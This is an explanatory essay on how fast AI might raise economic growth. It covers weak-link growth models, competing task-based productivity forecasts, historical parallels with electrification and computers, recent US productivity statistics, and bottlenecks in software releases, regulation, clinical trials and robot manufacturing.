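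The history of computing since 1970 is evidence for weak links. Charles Jones, cited in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Weak links explain this because computers improved enormously at tasks that made up only part of the work.

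### How long weak links could delay an acceleration

Jones and Tonetti build this into a model of the whole economy, in which either people or machines can do each task. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Growth came mostly from handing more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped doing so in 1950, at least 87 percent of their TFP growth since then would not have happened, even though existing machines would have kept improving.

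For the future, the researchers let automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

| | AI continues past automation | Every industry becomes like computing |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent by 2075 | almost 10 percent by 2040 |
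| Income per person in 2060 | 13 percent above trend | infinite, if machines can do every task |

Growth accelerates in both cases. It accelerates slowly in the first because people still do some essential tasks, though fewer over time. In the second, weak links delay the explosion but don't prevent it. The explosion comes about 40 years after the start in the full model, compared with about 23 years in a simpler formula that leaves out the details of automation.

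If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. Their examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night and running a kindergarten class. In the first scenario, however, whether machines can eventually do everything makes no visible difference for about 75 years, and the pace of automation matters much more over that period.

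The boundary between the two outcomes is narrow. In the researchers' approximation, growth eventually explodes if

(people's own improvement + x / (1 − σ)) / output growth

is greater than 1, where x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, people improving by 0.5 percent a year and output growing by 3 percent, x must exceed about 1.75 percent. The estimate for American business is 1.7 percent, and the estimate for the computer industry is 4 percent. A small increase in the speed of automation would therefore move the whole economy across the boundary, although the explosion could still be very far off.

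These figures rely on a rough history of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list important tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation happened half as fast as they estimate, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage over people in American business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The claim that growth depends on automating more tasks seems sound, but the dates in the simulations deserve little confidence.

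*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth to weak links, the tasks that hold the economy back. Optimists reply that AI and robots may eventually do nearly every task, leaving few weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, because it expects automation to come much sooner.

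Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, allows that machines might do every task but argues that the large gains arrive only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about timing. Past automation is a good guide to that timing only if AI spreads from task to task as slowly as earlier machines did. One system that could learn most jobs would spread faster, but factories would still have to build the robots.

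Most forecasters agree with Jones about the near future. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year.

### Two forecasts from one formula

Other economists add up the savings from tasks that AI can already do, rather than using long-run models. They rely on Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 5 percent of GDP and becomes 20 percent cheaper, the economy saves resources worth 1 percent of GDP, so TFP rises by about 1 percent. The rule holds for small savings, whatever the elasticity of substitution.

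Daron Acemoglu of MIT used this formula in 2024 to forecast AI's effect over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024) applied it in *AI and Growth* with their own reading of the evidence. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
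| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

Acemoglu's calculation is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066. In it, AI takes on 4.6 percent of the economy's work (0.20 × 0.23) and saves 27 percent of the labour cost there, and labour makes up about half of the value. Aghion and Bunel's calculation is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068. They forecast that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Acemoglu forecasts less than 0.1.

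No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply. Both sets of numbers were defensible in 2024, so the formula mainly shows how little economists knew about which tasks AI could do profitably. Acemoglu suspected that even his own figure was too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. But both forecasts relied on evidence about models that are now far out of date.

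Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect without using tasks, by comparing it with earlier technological revolutions. If the comparison holds, AI should add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the decade. That range is higher than either task-based result, but sceptics dispute the comparison.

Korinek and colleagues updated the task formula in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Their three scenarios for 2030 raise TFP by 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent. In the most extreme scenario, AI could affect half of the work people do and performs 60 percent of that half. GDP growth then reaches 15 percent a year, even without rapid advances in robotics. The researchers don't estimate how likely any scenario is, so the last one only shows what such growth would require.

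### What the task formula leaves out

The formula gives a one-time rise in the level of productivity from doing existing tasks more cheaply. It leaves out new products and, more importantly, AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses its effect on research in a single sentence. The essay argues that heavier use of computing in research could by itself double productivity growth. In *What AI means for growth and jobs*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel also treat the automation of ideas as a separate source of growth.

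We can roughly estimate the size of the omission with the idea production function. Suppose TFP is growing by 1 percent a year and AI permanently doubles research effort, with λ at 1 and β at 3.4. TFP growth jumps to 2 percent, then slowly returns to 1 percent as ideas get harder to find. After ten years TFP is almost 8 percent higher than it would have been, a gain more than ten times Acemoglu's total. Eventually it is 23 percent higher.

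But nobody can double the economy's research effort overnight, and discoveries take time to accumulate. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, research spending is about a third higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but the increase by 2030 is only 0.6 percent. The researchers say their estimates of this effect are probably a lower bound, because the estimates omit some of the feedback between research and automation. A forecast that ignores AI's effect on research will therefore be only slightly off for the next few years, but it could be very wrong by 2050.

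### What would make the stagnation record decisive

If people, or experiments that take years, remained essential to research, the record since 1970 would be close to decisive evidence about growth with AI. AI could raise research effort only until the people or the experiments became the bottleneck. After that, with a return of 0.3, each 1 percent of growth in research effort would sustain only 0.3 percent of growth in technology, as in the past. If people also had to keep doing some essential tasks in production, AI would affect the economy much as computers did, with very rapid progress in some tasks and ordinary growth overall.

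The same record would be almost irrelevant if AI could do all research and machines could do all production, including making more machines. It describes a period when the number of researchers depended on birth rates, schooling and budgets. If ideas became harder to find, growth would accelerate later, but this could not prevent the acceleration, because each doubling of output would fund twice as many researchers.

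The first set of assumptions fits today's world, and the second describes a world that AI companies are trying to create. Economic history can help estimate the elasticity of substitution and the return to research, but not the share of tasks that AI and robots will be able to do, because no earlier technology could learn new jobs the way AI might.

The cause of the slowdown matters here too, because a weak link can be a building permit as well as a task that is hard for machines. The growth models do not model how quickly a planning office changes its rules.

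## How fast AI can change production outside software

Growth models show what an economy could eventually do with a technology, but they mostly leave out the years firms need to install it and reorganise their work around it. Electricity and computers both took decades to raise productivity noticeably.

### Electric motors and the Solow paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for about thirty years, yet output per hour was growing more slowly than it had in the 1950s. Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

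Growth accounting partly explains how computers could be in every office and still add little to economic growth. If computers earned 1 percent of national income and firms increased their stock of computers by 25 percent each year, computers would add only 0.25 percentage points to annual growth.

The economic historian Paul David gave a more hopeful explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920.

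A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. Long shafts wasted power, so owners built compact factories on several floors and placed machines where the shaft could drive them. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

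The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move to single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Annual TFP growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David calculated that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of that increase. The switch was slow because owners had little reason to abandon old factories that still worked.

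Daly (2026), the president of the San Francisco Fed, also uses electrification to argue in *The AI Moment?* that transformations take time. The comparison fits manufacturing better than office work. Office workers can use a language model on the computers they already have, but a manufacturer that wants AI-controlled robots is more like the factory owner of 1900, because its existing equipment still works and replacing it early is expensive.

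David's account passed one test when productivity growth revived about five years after he published it. Dourado doubts that computers caused the revival and suggests that the opening of trade with China may explain it better, but the rapid gains at computer makers fit David's account well. Even so, a slow start doesn't show that a technology will succeed later, because failed technologies also start slowly.

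### How the productivity J-curve works

The same mismatch returned in the 2010s, when machine learning was improving quickly and productivity growth was weak. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) considered four explanations. Hopes for the technology might be false, the statistics might miss the gains, a few firms might capture the gains while wasting resources competing for them, or firms might need time to adapt. They thought the last explanation was the most important.

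They later also described a measurement problem, the productivity J-curve. Syverson explains that firms have to train staff and redesign their procedures before AI is much use to them, but the statistics count this investment as a running cost.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year reorganising the work around AI. The new procedures then let each worker make 1.1 units a year.

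| Stage | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output including the new procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Investment | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 22 percent, while true productivity rises by only 10 percent and never falls. A separate error makes TFP too high in the last row. The new procedures are a form of capital, but statisticians don't count them as an input, so they attribute the whole gain to better technology.

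For earlier technologies, Syverson and his co-authors found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade, with a cumulative error of 10 percent or more. This makes the J-curve easy to misuse, because we would expect weak productivity figures both if firms are building uncounted assets and if AI isn't very useful to them. Telling these apart requires evidence on how much firms spend on reorganising and whether the biggest spenders later do better.

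### American productivity since 2019

So far, American labour productivity shows no sign of the initial dip. According to BLS, it has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, but that is only slightly above the 2.2 percent average since 1947. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, it rose by 2.4 percent. Figures for single quarters are much less reliable. BLS first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, then revised this to 4.9 percent.

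TFP has improved less. Annual BLS data show it grew 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, but growth slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. The San Francisco Fed series, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, is weaker still, with TFP falling at an annual rate of more than 2 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

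The two measures differ because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment or firms use their existing equipment more intensively. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, separates these effects for American business.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year | Part from TFP, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
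| 2005–2022 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Labour productivity growth rose by one percentage point after 2022, but only 0.2 points of that came from TFP. Investment and more intensive use of staff and machines contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. Data centres, for example, contain billions of dollars' worth of chips and employ few people, so building them raises capital per hour of work but not necessarily TFP.

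The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a statistical model to both measures. The model assumes that the economy alternates between long periods of high and low average growth, and estimates the probability that it is now in a high-growth period. That probability is 57 percent using labour productivity up to the end of 2025, but only 21 percent using TFP.

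The researchers are cautiously optimistic because the measures also diverged in 1996, early in the computing boom. When they gave the model only data up to 1997, labour productivity was again the more hopeful measure. But this is a single precedent, and an investment boom that brought no lasting productivity gains would produce the same divergence. The probabilities also predate the weak TFP figures for 2026.

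Syverson reads the record more favourably and says TFP shows the same pickup as labour productivity. The annual BLS figures partly support him, but the series corrected for intensity of use does not. The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* raises another possible error, that official statistics undercount immigrant workers. If their output is counted but their hours aren't, output per hour looks too high.

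### Whether AI caused the pickup

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. They think the pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, but the economists expect large and lasting effects in time. Financial markets have reacted strongly to AI, while output and employment data show few signs of a broad transformation (Federal Reserve, 2026).

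The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy. But the sector had already been averaging 7.7 percent growth a year since 2010, and it employs only 1.8 percent of workers. By a rough calculation, the 6 points above its earlier average added 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points to growth in the whole economy, depending on whether one weights the sector by jobs or output.

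If AI were driving the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use it most. Syverson finds that it tended to, but the relationship is too weak to rule out chance, largely because retail trade sped up without using much AI. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) also finds faster growth in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the overall improvement. Professional services, information, finance and education all use AI heavily, but in Li's figures only professional services, of the four, contribute more to productivity growth than before the pandemic. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent in the year to autumn 2026.

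Brynjolfsson is more confident. In February 2026 he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, and Fortune (2026) quotes his view that the economy was moving from investment into a "harvest phase". He cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend. BLS later put the 2025 figure at 2.2 percent.

He is ahead in his bet with Gordon, which is for $400 according to Marketplace (2025). Productivity growth so far is half a percentage point above the 1.8 percent he needs. In August 2026, 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66 percent chance of winning. That seems low given his lead, though a recession or a data revision could still make him lose.

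If Brynjolfsson wins his bet with Gordon, it would show that Gordon was too pessimistic about productivity, but not that AI was the reason. Brynjolfsson's co-author Daniel Rock told geekway that any effect of AI on today's productivity statistics probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is too new. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that the Congressional Budget Office added expected gains from AI to its main forecast in February 2026, so tax revenue could fall short if the gains don't arrive.

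### From written code to finished software

Software developers should face the fewest obstacles, because they adopted AI early and can install it without building anything, but even in software most of the gain from AI disappears before it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately.

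The table shows the combined effect of adopting tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage of production | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
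| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do to review code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, so more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing.

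Another obstacle is that customers may not use the additional products. The number of new apps grew on most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of newly launched apps did not grow on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so its findings might not apply there. Some of the gap may also be a delay. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may reach users months later, and that agents able to work alone became widely available only in mid-2025. A 30 percent rise in releases is also large by ordinary standards, since American output per hour, growing at 2.3 percent a year, takes almost twelve years to rise that much.

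### Dourado's four industries

In physical industries, the obstacle may be a planning board or a regulator rather than a backlog of code to review. In early 2023, Dourado expected AI to transform media but noted that media make up perhaps 2 percent of the world economy. As a teenager in the 1990s, he watched a jerky video clip over dial-up and decided that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he thinks he would have been right to predict that online video would add little to economic growth.

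In housing, he argues, the main obstacle is land-use policy. Slow permits and small projects hold builders back, which supports his view. He also once expected the internet to break the hold of American estate agents, who charge high commissions, but it did not. Lawsuits forced their trade association to change its rules in 2024, yet a year later buyers' agents were charging about 2.4 percent of the sale price, much as before. This suggests that removing one formal rule may not be enough to change an industry.

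Energy is a more mixed case. A typical American power project that opened in 2023 had applied for a grid connection almost five years earlier, compared with less than two years for projects that opened in 2008. AI could speed up the engineering studies that utilities require, but developers would still need land, permits and new transmission lines. Companies with enough money can sometimes avoid the wait for a grid connection. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an old factory in Memphis into a supercomputer in 122 days, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines. Local groups complained that it ran many of them without air permits. China installed more than five times as much solar capacity as the United States that year, so building faster than the United States does is technically possible.

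Driverless taxis fit Dourado's argument less well. Regulators in several American cities have allowed this new kind of transport, and Waymo's service is growing. The company began as a Google project in 2009 and did not offer fully driverless rides to the general public until 2020, mostly because the technology was hard to develop. Rules can still delay its expansion. When New York City first let Waymo test its cars in 2025, it allowed only eight, each with a trained person behind the wheel. Roads and railways are more like housing, because neighbours and officials can hold up every new project.

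These cases suggest that Dourado is right about building but too pessimistic about products that a company can operate on existing roads or its own land. Factories should have the same advantage, but they need physical equipment. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that American manufacturing capacity has grown almost entirely in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which account for only about 3 percent of what the country's factories produce. Other manufacturers, taken together, can still make less than they could before the pandemic. Where demand from data centres is greatest, it has so far mostly raised prices and imports.

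### How long clinical trials take

Clinical trials, Dourado's main example from medicine, are slow as well as expensive. The trade association BIO and its partners (2021), in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, give these averages:

| Stage | Time | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, mainly a test of safety | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2, a first test of whether the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
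| Phase 3, a large comparison with existing treatment or a placebo | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

Suppose AI chose drug candidates so well that twice as many passed phase 2. The share of candidates that reach patients would double to about 16 percent, and developers would spend much less on failed attempts for each approved drug. But the first of these drugs would still take about ten years to reach patients. AI can therefore greatly increase the number of new drugs before it much reduces the time each one takes to develop.

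An early example is rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed with AI to treat a fatal lung disease. Insilico took about 18 months to choose a biological target and design a molecule. It gave the drug to the first volunteers in late 2021. In mid-2025, it published encouraging results from a 12-week trial of 71 patients, but a large phase 3 trial was still to come.

More effective drugs would also allow shorter trials, up to a point. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect it is designed to detect, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter of the patients. Suppose a trial needs 4,000 patients, enrols 200 a month and follows each for two years. Recruitment takes 20 months and the whole trial takes 44. With 1,000 patients, recruitment takes 5 months and the whole trial takes 29. Recruitment time falls by three quarters, but the trial is only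 about a third shorter because each patient must still be followed for two years.

Covid-19 showed how much of the usual delay in developing and testing medicines people can remove. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in January 2020, building on years of earlier research, and American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Faster design could have saved at most two days. Testing was quick because governments paid in advance, companies overlapped the trial phases, and infections were common enough to produce results within months. In Britain, the RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient nine days after researchers drafted the protocol. It took about three months to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

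Much of the ordinary delay is therefore institutional. But both examples concerned a disease that made people ill within days. A treatment meant to prevent dementia or slow ageing might need years of observation, unless researchers find an early sign, such as a blood test result, that reliably predicts whether the treatment works. AI might help find such signs, but researchers would first have to confirm in patients that they are reliable.

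### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, acknowledges most of these obstacles, but in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he forecasts that powerful AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei names five limits on how much extra intelligence helps with a problem. Cells and machines work at their own speed, some fields lack data, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws may stand in the way, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He thinks these limits hold firmly at first, but that more intelligence gradually makes it possible to get around many of them, for example through better experiments or laboratory methods that make animal tests unnecessary. This is why he predicts about a tenfold acceleration instead of a hundredfold one.

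His main reason for optimism is that much of biology's progress comes from a few powerful methods, such as gene editing and genome sequencing. Small teams often discovered these methods, sometimes long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. If researchers often miss such opportunities, millions of AI scientists could find many more.

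That account is plausible for discovery but weaker as a forecast of medicine. At the usual pace of 10.5 years, a drug that enters trials when powerful AI arrives would win approval just after Amodei's decade ends. His timetable therefore requires much faster trials as well as better drugs. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and cites the Covid vaccines as an exception. More effective drugs can be tested on fewer patients, which shortens recruitment, but trials for conditions that develop over years would still take years.

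He also suggests that human lifespans could double to 150 years, just as average lifespans nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But few child deaths are left to prevent, so another doubling would require a treatment that slows ageing, and such treatments are among the hardest things to test quickly.

*The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Markus' Academy, 2026) puts Amodei's projection for the whole economy at 10 to 20 percent growth a year, which is near the top of the range of forecasts and at the opposite extreme from Acemoglu's. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

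They recommend thinking about levels of income instead of growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, and one that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in that time. They argue that double-digit growth requires several things at once. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, customers must keep spending heavily on what machines produce, firms must invest enough to produce it, and AI must speed up research without causing ruinous cyberattacks. They suspect that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own surroundings, where change is fast. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

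### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how physical production could escape these limits. It describes three stages. First, AI tells each human worker what to do and how to do it well. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots are good enough to take over. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories, doubling the number of both about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

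Factories now have about 4.7 million industrial robots. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 4.8 billion in ten years. But at the 2024 pace of installation, a single doubling would take almost nine years, even if no robots wore out.

Individual factories can already grow this fast. Tesla broke ground for a car plant in Shanghai in January 2019 and delivered the first cars by the end of the year. American manufacturers raised military aircraft output from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944. But Tesla could buy machines and parts from existing suppliers, and the wartime factories took labour and materials from civilian industry. When everything has to grow at once, the mines, power stations and toolmakers must double their output too. Even with wartime mobilisation and many unemployed workers at the start, the American economy grew by less than 19 percent in its best year, 1942.

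The wartime record is a reason for caution about how fast production can grow, but it can't rule out the second stage. The number of available workers limited wartime production, and self-building robots would remove that limit. That record matters less than whether robots can do nearly all the jobs in the supply chain, including repairs and unusual tasks. If people have to do even a few of those jobs, output can't keep doubling every year for long.

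### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect slower change. They agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which make up much of the work in firms and governments.

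The slow electrification of factories and the gap between code and releases support this view. The Covid trials are partial evidence against it, because institutions moved many times faster than usual once the benefit was obvious and urgent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's position allows for this, since they urge governments to reform institutions and do not assume that institutions will always move at their present speed.

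Their argument applies least to an owner who controls the whole process. A hospital needs doctors, patients, insurers and regulators to agree before it can change how it treats people, while a company with its own land, power supply and robots needs consent from far fewer people. Only one country would also have to permit the first robot factories. China already installs more robots than any other country and approves factories quickly, so production could accelerate there while hospitals and planning offices elsewhere change at their usual pace. Other governments would then have a strong reason to loosen their rules, though voters might prefer tariffs.
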